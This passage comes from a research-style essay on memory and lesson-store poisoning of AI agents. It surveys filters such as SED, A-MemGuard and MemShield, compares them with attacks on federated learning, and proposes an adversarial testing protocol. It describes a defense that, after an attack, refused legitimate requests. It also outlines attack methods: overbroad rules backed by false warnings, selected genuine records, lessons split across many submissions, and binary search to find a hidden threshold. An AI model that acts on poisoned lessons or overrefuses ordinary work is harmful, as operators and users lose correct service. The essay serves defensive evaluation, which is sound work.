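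Noor and Jiang tried two repairs. The first gives the rule-writing model an example of a similar but legitimate request. The second generates eight legitimate requests, tests whether the new rule would block them, and narrows the rule if so. The table shows the share of legitimate requests that the agents completed. The results for gpt-oss-120b cover only the two tasks it could do reliably before the attack.

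| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100% | 100% |
| After the attack, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the test for overly broad rules | 88% | 60% |

The 52% for Nemotron differs from the 18 of 50 above because it comes from a second batch of runs. Neither repair brought the agents back to 100%. In some cases the rule already made an exception for legitimate requests, but the agent refused them anyway because they resembled the attack.

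The attack works only if the agent obeys the planted instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did in these tests, so SED had nothing to learn from. SED can also make this mistake without an attacker. In separate tests, the judge sometimes classified honest but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and the system then wrote rules against them. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

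They also made five attempts to corrupt SED more directly, for example by placing false claims in tool outputs that a harmful action had succeeded, and all five failed. The judge rejected the false claims in all ten cases and recognized harm spread over several harmless-looking steps in all three cases. Because the samples are small, ten out of ten is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 26%, and three out of three with one as high as about 63%. But the people who designed the attacks knew how the defense worked, and few other memory filters have faced such a test.

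A-MemGuard's store of past failures could have a similar weakness, since the agent has to revise any plan that resembles a failure. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of past failures the agent consulted from four to eight, its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 64% to 47%. An attacker who got honest reasoning classified as a failure might cause the same kind of damage deliberately, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

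The table lists the main tests.

| Filter | Attacks it faced | Adaptive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-scored sanitization, original test | 101 poisoned questions | No | Stored nothing with one model; stored 54 poisoned and 28 honest entries with the other |
| Trust-scored sanitization in MemPoison | 1,227 fixed cases | No | Corruption fell from 63% to 27% |
| A-MemGuard | AgentPoison, MINJA, misinformation among agents | No | AgentPoison on health records fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%; MINJA fell from about 67% to about 25% |
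| MemShield | Two coordinated attacks | No | Caught 99%; flagged 9.6% of clean batches |
| MemShield | Three ways of hiding the metadata | Yes, but not optimized | Caught 87%, 73% and 47% |
| Check on an entry's origin before acting | One direct attack, three forms of laundering | Partly | Stopped all of them |
| AprielGuard | Entries written to read like company policy | Yes | Caught none in 508 checks |
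| SED | One planted instruction that the agent obeyed | Yes | Still blocked the original attack; refused about half or more of the related honest requests |
| SED | Five attempts to corrupt its rules or judge | Yes, but few trials | All failed |

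## How far does the federated learning record apply to lessons written in text?

Most memory filters have never been tested against an attacker who searches for entries the filter would accept. The federated learning record suggests that such an attacker would often succeed, but the attacks in that record worked on lists of numbers. How far this evidence applies to written lessons depends on which parts of those attacks needed numbers.

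### The argument in general form

The reasoning behind the warning has four steps:

1. A filter accepts contributions that resemble honest ones.
2. Honest contributions differ from each other, so the filter has to accept a range of them.
3. Some contributions in that range do harm.
4. An attacker who knows the filter, or can run a copy of it, can look for the most harmful contribution that it accepts.

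*MEMSAD* treats memory poisoning as a game of this kind, in which the defender commits to a detector and the attacker then picks the best response. The attacker's problem is to

maximize harm(x) over every contribution x that the filter accepts

An attacker can search over sentences as well as vectors, as long as they can tell which of two sentences does more harm. But the methods that attackers used in federated learning relied on properties that sentences lack. An attacker can hide one enormous value only in an update with very many parameters. The shift in *A Little Is Enough* requires a mean and a standard deviation, and the search for γ requires an update that the attacker can scale. Small shifts add up only because the server applies each round's result on top of the last.

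Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule without memory can be safe, and a similar argument applies to text. Suppose 10 of 600 agents write that an airline now refuses refunds on bookings more than 90 days old. The airline may have changed its policy, and only those ten agents handled such a booking. Or an attacker may control all ten, and the policy has not changed. If the texts are identical, a filter that uses only the texts has to make the same decision in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

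Unlike the federated learning server, a lesson filter can check a lesson against an outside source, such as the airline's rule. The argument therefore applies only to filters that judge lessons solely by comparing them with each other.

### Do honest texts vary enough to hide an attack?

Some designers have applied the assumption behind the robust aggregation rules directly to text. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that allows for poor answers from honest agents, but assumes those answers are no more anomalous than a known probability distribution would predict.

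Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, measured how widely honest texts vary. In their system, each agent on a committee gives a verdict on a claim, with written reasons. A filter turns each answer into an embedding and accepts those within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central embedding. In a pilot with 10 tasks and 40 attacks, the malicious agents gave the same verdict as most honest agents and cited only real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning.

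Half the honest answers lay within 0.53 radians of the middle of their group, but one in ten lay more than 0.99 away. The attacks typically lay between 0.58 and 0.85 away, and 90% of those written to evade the filter got through. Widening the filter's limit to 0.99 would keep nine in ten honest answers but let in more than half of the attacks of every kind. Xu and colleagues describe this as the inequality from *A Little Is Enough* in a new setting, because the change the attacker needs is smaller than the variation among honest agents.

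A larger test used 200 attacks and 400 honest answers, and allowed each filter to reject 5% of the honest ones. The embedding filter caught between 0% and 8% of the attacks, while a simple check on wording, which needs no training, caught between 38% and 80%. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that no filter of any kind can work on free-text reasons. The abstract limits the claim to filters that use embeddings, which fits the evidence better. The attacks were prepared in advance at two levels of evasion, so a search aimed at the wording check might get more of them through.

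The other improvement was to change what the agents write. When Xu and colleagues made the agents fill in a more tightly specified format, the spread among honest agents' responses shrank about twentyfold, while the attacks stayed as far from the middle as before, so the filter could tell the attacks from the honest responses. This was a pilot with eight tasks, and all the agents were answering the same question. Agents that share a lesson store report on different tasks, so the spread among their honest lessons is probably wider.

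Tightening a filter without changing what agents write can lower their accuracy. In *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* (2026), which is not the benchmark of the same name, tightening a perplexity filter's threshold from 200 to 75 lowered the agent's accuracy from 86% to 71%, because the filter also discarded honest entries with unusual wording.

### A rule that is too broad

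A lesson is within the honest spread if an honest agent could plausibly have written it. One harmful example is a rule that held in one case but that the agent applies too widely.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, built an attack around such rules. The attacker picks an unusual method, has a language model find a rare problem on which it works, and keeps only methods that usually fail on ordinary problems. The attacker then adds a warning that something terrible would happen without the method, such as a fatal system crash or a wrong diagnosis, and submits all this as an ordinary user. The agent checks the solution, finds it correct, and writes itself a rule to use the method for similar problems.

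Under the attack, the accuracy of a GPT-4o agent that learned from experience fell from 91% to 40% on grade-school math problems. On tasks that involve calling tools, the agent's average number of steps rose from 1.18 to 2.87 because its new rules required unnecessary calls. When Wang and colleagues added a language model to audit inputs and memories for harmful or false content, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time on the math problems, compared with less than 15% for four existing attacks.

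The correct solutions did little harm without the warning. The attack succeeded 59% of the time on math, 52% on medical questions and 72% on tool use with the warning, compared with 15%, 10% and 18% without it. Wang and colleagues call their cases clean because the solutions are correct, but nothing supports the warnings. A filter that required evidence of the claimed disaster might stop much of this attack. The attack was also weak when most of the cases in a batch were ordinary, so a busy store that learns from many contributors at once would dilute it.

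### A true lesson from selected evidence

An attacker can also mislead an agent using only true records, by controlling which ones the agent learns from. *MemForm*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures this with 1,016 cases built from 235 scenarios. In each scenario, one action is right only under a limited condition and another is right otherwise. An agent reads a few records of past tasks, writes a memory of at most 120 words, and then makes a new decision using the memory but not the records.

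Each case has a clean version and a poisoned version. Three of the benchmark's five categories concern the records:

- In evidence poisoning, both versions have four records, but three of those in the poisoned version are forged.
- In scope poisoning, both versions have six records, all genuine. The poisoned version emphasizes successes that make the limited action look right in general.
- In selection poisoning, both versions draw on the same nine genuine records and keep four. The poisoned version keeps a different four, with about one in common.

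The remaining two categories write a bad policy directly into memory and change the order in which the agent processes its records.

In one scenario, a support agent should merge two customer tickets only if their account and order numbers match. A forged record describes an agent merging tickets from different accounts and the customer getting the delivery information. A genuine record could also mislead, because an agent might once have merged two unverified tickets that happened to concern the same request. That would not make it safe to merge the next unverified pair.

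The benchmark counts only questions that the agent answered correctly both with no memory and with the clean memory. The table shows how often the poisoned memory then led the agent to pick the attacker's choice from a list of actions.

| Model | Evidence poisoning (forged records) | Scope poisoning (genuine records) | Selection poisoning (genuine records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% |
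| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% |

For five of the six models, attacks that selected genuine records succeeded more often than attacks that forged them. Small gaps mean little because the eligible questions differ between categories and models, but the gap for Claude Sonnet 5 is large. Checking records for forgery would not prevent most of this harm.

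Screening the text did not help much either. Five defenses, including a language model that judged each entry, lowered the success rates for these three categories by at most 6.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every record in scope and selection poisoning was true, so there were no false or malicious statements for a filter to detect.

The benchmark's designers never used the models' responses to choose or improve cases, so these attacks are not adaptive. An attacker who did might do more damage. Selection poisoning, however, assumes that the attacker can influence which records the system keeps. Someone with one account on a lesson store usually cannot influence whether other people's records are kept, but can choose which of their own tasks to report.

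### Where lessons are easier to defend

A lesson makes a specific claim, such as that a tool rejects a certain file type, and a person or program can often check it directly. The defenses proposed by Fang and colleagues also tested contributions, but the server could only observe how an update affected the whole model.

Reading a lesson without testing it is less reliable. *MemMorph* (2026) describes poisoned records written to look like ordinary experience. A language model that audited the memory lowered their success rate by 23.7 points, but they still worked on more than half of the tasks. Testing can also miss a poisoned lesson if the tester tries it only on the kind of task it came from. In MemForm's scope poisoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the poisoned memory chose correctly on 99.4% of questions inside the rule's proper scope but on 26.7% outside it.

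A lesson can also carry its source, though this may not help much to tell entries apart in a shared store. Gao and colleagues tested a defense that weighted entries by source, with 0.7 for the user's own input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. In a lesson store, almost every entry comes from another agent, so almost all would get the same low weight. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the agent writes the harmful rule itself, which also hides the attack's origin.

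The task records behind the lesson would be a more useful source. When the agent in MemForm formed its memory from all nine records instead of the poisoned four, correct choices rose from 28.8% to 96.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 47.6% to 93.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the gain may come from having more records, but the result still suggests that a filter with access to what a contributor left out could catch harm that is invisible in the lesson. In the systems that copy federated learning most closely, however, the task records stay with the contributors.

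Text also has no γ that an attacker can gradually turn up until the filter objects. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, replaced the dial with a list. Their program starts from a genuine memory entry and generates small, plausible changes. For example, it might change a note that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval into one that a particular account is pre-authorized. A language model removes changes that look untypical. The program then tries the rest on copies of the agent and measures

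regret = average of (loss with the changed entry − loss with the original entry)

where the loss on a task is the share of its requirements that the agent fails to meet. If a task has three requirements and a change makes the agent miss two more of them, the regret on that task is 0.67. The attacker writes the change with the highest average regret into the real memory, once.

Choosing by regret increased the loss by 0.100 more than choosing at random. Choosing by attack success rate increased it by only 0.013 more, although attacks then succeeded 17.8 points more often. In 91.4% of cases, the program could also show statistically that its choice was close to the most harmful on the list. That guarantee doesn't cover texts outside the list, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage compared with the attacks on Krum, where the best γ was the best of all the points along a line.

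An attacker on a lesson store may never learn whether a lesson got in or what it did, but this matters only if the attacker has nowhere to practice. The attack by Zou and colleagues needs feedback on copies of the agent beforehand but none afterward. Changes they chose using one type of memory still did substantial harm in several others, though less in stores that keep memories in fixed fields. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker optimizes text on its own undefended systems and uses it unchanged, without knowledge of the victim's defense or feedback from it. The text remained substantially effective against filters.

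### Where lessons are harder to defend

With plain averaging over 1,000 clients, each client contributes 0.1% of the result. If an agent retrieves five lessons for a task, each is a fifth of the lessons it reads, however many the store holds. A retrieved lesson's influence is closer to that of an update chosen by Krum, because the server applied only that update.

*RoPoLL* (2026) describes a similar difference for panels of language models that grade answers. These panels have 3 to 13 members and decide once, so the error in each decision matters more than the sum of errors over thousands of rounds. An attacker's lesson has to do harm by itself, because thousands of small effects will not add up automatically, but nothing dilutes it once an agent has retrieved it and decided to follow it.

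A stored lesson also stays the same until someone deletes or revises it, whereas in federated learning, honest training usually wears away the effect of a poisoned round after the attackers leave. Wang and colleagues found that their attack on tool use still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 further ordinary queries.

Errors by honest agents are also less likely to cancel out than in federated learning. Li and colleagues point out that agents built on similar models may invent the same plausible falsehood, so their errors are not independent. Several honest agents can then agree on a wrong lesson, and a filter that counts votes will keep it.

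Honest agents can also disagree because they work in different circumstances. In the medical network that Li and colleagues propose, a rural clinic without advanced heart imaging and a large teaching hospital might learn different ways to investigate the same symptoms. Each lesson could be right where it was written but harmful elsewhere.

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied teams in which each specialist agent has part of the evidence needed to answer a question, and a coordinator combines what they send. They observe that an honest agent may be an outlier "precisely because it saw information that other specialists did not." When they removed an essential specialist, the coordinator got 10 of 21 previously correct answers wrong. A filter that removed the agent with the most unusual contribution could cause the same kind of errors even if there were no attacker.

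Brito and Baquero's attack results are closer to federated learning than to text, because each specialist sends its hidden state, the numbers that a language model computes as it reads, along with a short written statement. One filter rejected hidden states of unusual size. An attacker with full access to the model kept its states within the normal size range and cut the share of correct answers from 32% to 8%, and the filter detected no attacks. Brito and Baquero then added a cryptographic check that the state had not changed on its way to the coordinator. It accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. It does not protect against a malicious specialist that signs its own message. A signed lesson would have the same limit, since the signature proves who sent it but not that it is true.

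Searching for wording also takes little effort, because a language model can propose and revise candidates automatically. Even against PIGuard, a typical successful search took only a few dozen queries.

### What the precedent establishes

The federated learning record gives good reason to treat fixed attacks as weak evidence that a lesson filter is safe. This conclusion requires only that some accepted lessons do harm and that an attacker can find them, and both are true for text. The auditor accepted many of the overbroad rules in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues found the most harmful entry on a list without using vectors. The error from relying on fixed attacks can also be similar in size, since Krum and PIGuard both withstood fixed attacks and then failed badly against adaptive ones.

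Not every defense in federated learning failed, so the record does not establish that every lesson filter must fail. Norm-bounding kept overall accuracy almost unchanged under tailored attacks when the attacker controlled a realistic share of a large app's clients. In tests by Zou and colleagues, no candidate change did harm when the memory had a strict format, because the format left no room for a consequential false claim.

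A filter can therefore work if little of what it accepts could do harm, or if the attacker cannot get enough contributions into the store. Both conditions are harder to meet when agents write freely and anyone can sign up. A strict format, however, excludes many of the unusual observations that make a shared store worth having.

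## What should a filter have to show before it is trusted?

Some lesson filters may be good enough to rely on, but results against fixed attacks don't show an operator which ones. Researchers in neighboring fields have already worked out much of a better test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing image classifiers that are supposed to withstand attack. Khan and colleagues made a recommendation for each of the six pitfalls they found in federated learning, and Nasr and colleagues drew lessons for testers from the twelve defenses they broke.

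Security agencies began to cover agent memory in 2026. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from five countries list memory among the parts of an agent and warn that each part can introduce vulnerabilities. In July, the Directorate recommended regular red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, includes memory poisoning in its top ten for agents, as its co-lead explains in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). Operators who follow the advice to test regularly must still decide what to test and what counts as a pass.

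The table combines these sources into nine requirements. A requirement marked "Inferred" follows from a known failure, but none of the sources recommends it.

| Requirement | Failure behind it | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| A written threat model | Tests with random values against an attacker who supposedly knew the rule | Carlini and colleagues |
| Results for each level of attacker knowledge | Claims that attackers could not adapt because they lacked information | Carlini and colleagues, in part |
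| Attacks by outsiders with a stated budget | Thirteen defenses that fell after their designers had tried adaptive attacks | Nasr and colleagues, in part |
| A baseline with no filter | Attack success rates of 0% on a model that resisted without any defense | Carlini and colleagues |
| Success counted at the harmful action | A-MemGuard's 2% at retrieval, which became up to 36% in the agent's final actions | Inferred |
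| Many small contributions over time | Small shifts that added up in federated learning | Inferred |
| False rejection of rare but correct lessons | Krum and the median, which ignored eight of ten classes | Khan and colleagues, adapted from accuracy per class |
| Attacks that make the filter block honest work | A defense that learned to refuse legitimate requests | Inferred |
| New tests after every change | Thresholds fitted to honest data that later changed | Security agencies, in general terms |

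### Writing down the attacker

Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without these, either no experiment could contradict a defense's claims or a trivial one would. For a lesson filter, the goal has to be an event that a tester can recognize and count, such as another customer's agent installing a package that the attacker controls, rather than something as vague as "corrupting the store". Capabilities include the number of accounts, how many lessons each can submit per day and for how long, and whether the attacker can also plant text in material that honest agents read.

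A tester should then keep to the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack outside that model useful research but not a break of the defense. Deshmukh and colleagues state that a single poisoned entry is out of scope for MemShield, so getting one past it does not refute their claim. However, MemShield was not built for operators whose attackers can plant single entries, so operators should read a filter's exclusions before its results.

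### What the attacker knows

A tester should cover the same four combinations of attacker knowledge as in federated learning, with the filter in place of the server's rule and other agents' lessons in place of the honest updates. An attacker can see those lessons much more easily than honest updates, because the store is of little use unless agents can read it.

Carlini and colleagues also want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule from cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and no one can extract it by querying the system. A hidden cutoff usually can be extracted this way. Suppose a filter scores lessons from 0 to 1 and rejects those above a secret value. An attacker who can run the scoring model submits a lesson that scores 0.5. If it appears in the store, the cutoff is higher,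 so the attacker next submits one that scores 0.75. Each submission halves the remaining range, so ten locate the cutoff to within 0.001.

A filter could instead pick one of several judge instructions at random for each lesson. The attacker cannot predict the next choice but can look for a lesson that passes under most of the instructions. To test a randomized defense, Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random choice and confirming that the attack works, then turning the randomness back on. If the attack fails even with the choice fixed, the attack is probably faulty.

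Testing all four combinations is another such check. An attacker who knows more can ignore the extra information, so it should do at least as well as one who knows less. If it does clearly worse, the tester has not found the best attack and should not report the result as the filter's strength.

### Who attacks, and with what budget

A filter's designers should attack it first because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. But designers also have a reason to stop once an attack fails, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them.

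Tramèr and colleagues describe how outsiders can go further. They read each paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, tested those guesses, and built an attack around the ones that held up. They then revised the attack as they learned from each attempt. This takes time, and few researchers do it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. An operator therefore cannot assume that someone else has attacked a filter seriously.

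Outsiders also need working code to test a filter. When researchers re-examined a group of defenses in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers full details of the defense and an easy way to query it.

An attacker's budget against a lesson store includes queries to a private copy of the filter, submissions to the real store, accounts, days and hours of skilled work. An attacker can easily query a private copy many times, so a low limit on those queries would be hard to justify. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, where few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the attacker's effort. If the success rate rises, the search had not finished, and the first measured rate is only a minimum.

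Testers should also calculate the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose there are ten scenarios, and one attack works in the first four while another works in the next four. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds in 80%. Carlini and colleagues ask for this combined figure.

### Counting harm instead of entries

Running the same attacks with the filter switched off shows how much of the protection comes from the filter. It also tests the attacks, because an attack that fails against an unprotected agent gives no evidence about the filter. Carlini and colleagues add that testers should try any new attack on a defense they know to be weak. For a lesson filter, the weak defense could be a copy with the cutoff set so high that it accepts nearly everything.

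Counting only the poisoned lessons that filters accept can rank the filters in the wrong order. Suppose filter A accepts 2 of 100 poisoned lessons, both written to match common tasks, and agents act on each 200 times. Filter B accepts 20, but their odd wording means that agents seldom retrieve them and act on each only once. Filter A accepts a tenth as many poisoned lessons but allows 400 harmful actions, while filter B allows 20. A tester should report how many poisoned lessons the system stored, how many an agent retrieved and how many harmful actions they caused.

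A test needs a way to decide whether harm occurred. Nasr and colleagues found that language models used as raters can be unreliable, since the same tricks can fool them and the systems they rate. Testers can avoid much of this problem by choosing a harmful action that ordinary software can detect, such as installing a package. If they need a model as a rater, people should check a sample of its ratings.

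Incident reports may not record a filter's failures. In October 2026, three US agencies defined a category of incident for AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, which puts those actions outside the category. Actions caused by a poisoned lesson would probably fall outside it too, so an operator who counted only these incidents could miss every failure of its filter.

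### Slow attacks

Most published tests of memory filters submit all their poisoned entries at once, but someone attacking a real store can spread them over weeks. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary of the OWASP entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists repeated small taints that gradually shift what an agent has stored.

To test a filter, an attacker can split one harmful rule into many lessons that each look reasonable. For example, one lesson might be that the signature check on internal packages is slow, another that an internal package failed the check but worked fine, and a third that a team skipped the check for a week without trouble. If the store merges related lessons, as IBM's system does, the merging model may write "skip the signature check for internal packages", which no contributor submitted. A filter that checks only submissions will never examine that rule, so the filter should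 also check the merged lessons.

The test has to last longer than any time limit the filter uses. A filter that trusts accounts after a month of good behavior, for example, needs a simulated attack of more than a month. Testers can speed this up by giving lessons artificial dates, as long as the filter reads the dates from the same place as in real use.

### What the filter does to honest lessons

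For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend showing how accuracy on honest inputs changes with the cutoff. This means reporting a lesson filter's false rejection rate and attack success rate together at several cutoffs. Otherwise a designer can report attack results at one cutoff and results on honest lessons at another.

A filter can have a low average false rejection rate and still reject the lessons that matter most. Khan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each client and each class of data. In a lesson store, the most important group is rare but correct lessons. The tester can collect these by taking lessons that only one or two contributors wrote and checking that each works. Krauß and Dmitrienko found that existing filters in federated learning struggled when some clients held kinds of data that others lacked entirely, which they consider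 the most realistic situation. A tester can reproduce this with contributors whose tasks do not overlap. For example, if only one team uses a certain accounting system, all its lessons will look unusual.

An attacker may also want the filter to reject honest lessons, much as Noor and Jiang's attack made Self-Evolving Defense refuse legitimate requests. To check for this, the tester runs a fixed set of honest lessons and tasks before and after the attack. This test matters most for filters that learn from what they reject or become stricter about a topic after seeing malicious lessons about it. An attacker who wanted agents to stop using a rival's product could submit crude attacks that mention the product, so that the filter starts rejecting honest lessons about it too.

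### What zero successes can and cannot show

Suppose 300 attacks on a filter all fail. If each has the same true success rate p and the tries are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By convention, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no success falls to 5%. After n failures, that limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

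For 300 failures it is just under 1%.

| Attacks, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if a test shows that at most 1% of attacks succeed, an attacker who also gets 300 tries could still have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. With 20 accounts that each submit five lessons a day, 300 tries take three days. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 17,500 failed attacks in a row.

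The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If the 300 attacks are ten rewordings each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively made 30 tries and the limit is 9.5%.

More tries do not help if they are all of the wrong kind, because the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 0% of the time with a fixed text and 71% of the time with an adaptive search. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who can work out where the failure lies needs only one try.

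A filter must reject very few honest lessons, because poisoned ones are rare. Suppose a store receives 100,000 lessons a day, of which 10 are poisoned. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of honest lessons discards about 1,000 of them a day. If it also catches nine of the ten poisoned lessons, fewer than 1 in 100 of its rejections are poisoned. Reviewing each rejected lesson for one minute would take about 17 hours a day. If the filter wrongly rejected only 0.01%, it would discard about 10 honest lessons a day, and the review would take about 20 minutes. To confirm a rate that low, a tester would have to run the filter on about 30,000 honest lessons without a single rejection.

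### After a change

A test result applies to the filter, agents and lessons as they were during the test. A new version of the judge model, a different cutoff or a new group of customers can change all the numbers. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend recalibrating MemShield's judge with at least 200 clean batches instead of 30, which would lower the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 5.5%. That guarantee no longer holds when a store adds a new kind of task, because the new batches don't resemble the ones used for calibration.

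Operators can save every successful attack and replay it after each change. This catches old weaknesses that come back, but it cannot replace a search for new attacks, since recorded attacks often fail against a different model. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the five countries' agencies advise operators to keep reassessing agents against "evolving threat models". A sensible schedule would add a new search by outsiders whenever the judge model changes or agents gain new powers.

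### One filter from claim to verdict

The following filter, its results and its pass marks are all invented. A company runs coding agents for 400 customers, and the agents share a store that receives 100,000 lessons a day. The agents can edit code and install packages on their own. A judge model scores each new lesson from 0 to 1 for signs of malice, and the system rejects any that score above 0.8. The system also gives the judge the three most similar rejected lessons as examples. The filter's vendor reports that none of 300 known attacks succeeded and that the false rejection rate was 1%.

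The company first writes down its threat model, which excludes its own staff. The attacker wants another customer's agent to install a package that the attacker controls. They know how the filter is designed, can run a copy of the filter and can read the store. They have 20 accounts, each of which can submit five lessons a day for 30 days, for a total of 3,000 lessons.

It then sets three pass marks before anyone runs a test:

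- Adaptive attacks lead to an installation in at most 5% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. With 60 scenarios, this requires zero successes.
- The filter rejects at most 5% of rare, correct lessons.
- After an attack on the filter itself, acceptance of honest lessons on any topic falls by at most 2 percentage points.

With no filter, the vendor's 300 attacks cause 120 installations, so they were real threats and the filter stopped them. An outside team then gets the code, two weeks and 500 private queries for each of the 60 scenarios. With the filter off, the team succeeds in 48 scenarios. The table gives the team's successes with the filter on.

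| | Cannot read others' lessons | Can read others' lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the filter | 4 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Knows the filter | 15 of 60 | 27 of 60 |

The last cell, with a success rate of 45%, matches the company's threat model. With only 60 scenarios, the true rate could be between about 33% and 58%, but a single success was enough to miss the pass mark. When the team doubles its queries to 1,000, it succeeds in 33 scenarios, so the 45% estimate was too low.

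The successful lessons read like routine notes. They report that a package fails to build on a certain system and name a replacement that works. The judge cannot tell from the text that the replacement is malicious. The attackers can read the store to copy the style of genuine notes and see which broken packages agents are struggling with.

Splitting the attack into 20 lessons over a simulated month works in 30 of the 60 scenarios. The company keeps testing after the first successful attack to learn what to repair.

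Testers collect 10,000 honest lessons and confirm that each one is correct. The filter rejects 100 of them, which matches the vendor's 1%. But this overall rate doesn't show that the filter rejects 30% of the rare lessons (60 of 200) and only 0.4% of the others (40 of 9,800).

Finally, the attackers submit 50 openly malicious lessons about a popular database tool. The filter correctly rejects them all. The rejected lessons then serve as the judge's examples whenever an honest lesson mentions the tool, and acceptance of honest lessons about it falls from 98% to 61%.

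The filter misses all three pass marks, so the company should not let it decide alone which lessons can lead an agent to install software. It still has some value, because it stopped every known attack and cut the skilled team's success rate from 80% to 45% at the same budget. The company could keep the filter and allow agents to install packages only from an approved list that no lesson can change. It could also stop showing the judge its past rejections, and send unusual lessons to a separate area where a program tries them out before they are discarded or stored. Any of these changes would mean restarting the tests.

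### Objections to the protocol

The protocol is expensive. The example has 60 scenarios and four levels of attacker knowledge, with 500 queries for each combination, or 120,000 queries in total. At two seconds per call to a judge model, that takes about 67 hours, or under four hours with 20 calls running in parallel. Running the agents to see whether they cause harm takes longer, and the outside team's two weeks probably cost the most. But one successful attack can be enough to fail a filter, so testers can start with the best-informed attacker and run the full test only on filters that survive. Operators who use the same filter could also share the work of attacking it, though each would still need to test it on its own honest lessons.

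Published attacks can help criminals. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their methods, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous because developers would go on relying on defenses that don't work. The risk of misuse is greater for a store in use than for a research prototype, since anyone could submit a published text to it the same day. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that researchers, not criminals, have carried out most memory poisoning so far, which gives organizations time to prepare. Careless publication could shorten that time. Testers could tell the operator first, allow time for repairs, and then publish the method and success rates without the exact texts.

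No test can prove a filter safe. Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and according to Nasr and colleagues, the most an evaluation can do is try to break a defense and fail. But some failed attempts are much better evidence than others. Suppose that one filter in five is sound, and that fixed attacks expose only 5% of the unsound ones. Of 100 filters, all 20 sound ones and 76 of the 80 unsound ones pass, so a filter that passes has about a 21% chance of being sound. If a strong adaptive test exposes 90% of the unsound filters, only 8 of them pass, and the chance rises to 71%.

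Mathematical proofs could in principle do better, but Carlini and colleagues caution that a proof for an image classifier usually covers only a specific set of examples. A proof about the lessons in a test set would likewise not cover the new lessons that attackers write.

A filter that misses some attacks may still be worth having as one layer of several, as the invented filter illustrates. But two filters that each let through 10% of attacks will together let through 1% only if their failures are independent. An attacker who optimizes against both at once, as Krauß and Dmitrienko did in federated learning, may find lessons that pass both filters nearly as often as they would pass one. Each filter also rejects some honest lessons, so two filters with false rejection rates of 1% can discard up to 2% between them. Operators should therefore test layers together and measure what each one adds.

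### How high the bar should be

The harm a poisoned lesson can do depends on what the agents are allowed to do. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly advises matching controls to the risk of an agent's transactions, data and tools, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

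No agency attaches numbers to this advice in those accounts, but a rough calculation can. If an operator can tolerate a yearly loss L, expects c serious attack campaigns a year and would lose D each time one succeeded, the highest success rate it can accept is

L / (c × D)

Suppose L is $10,000 and c is 20. All the amounts in the table are illustrative.

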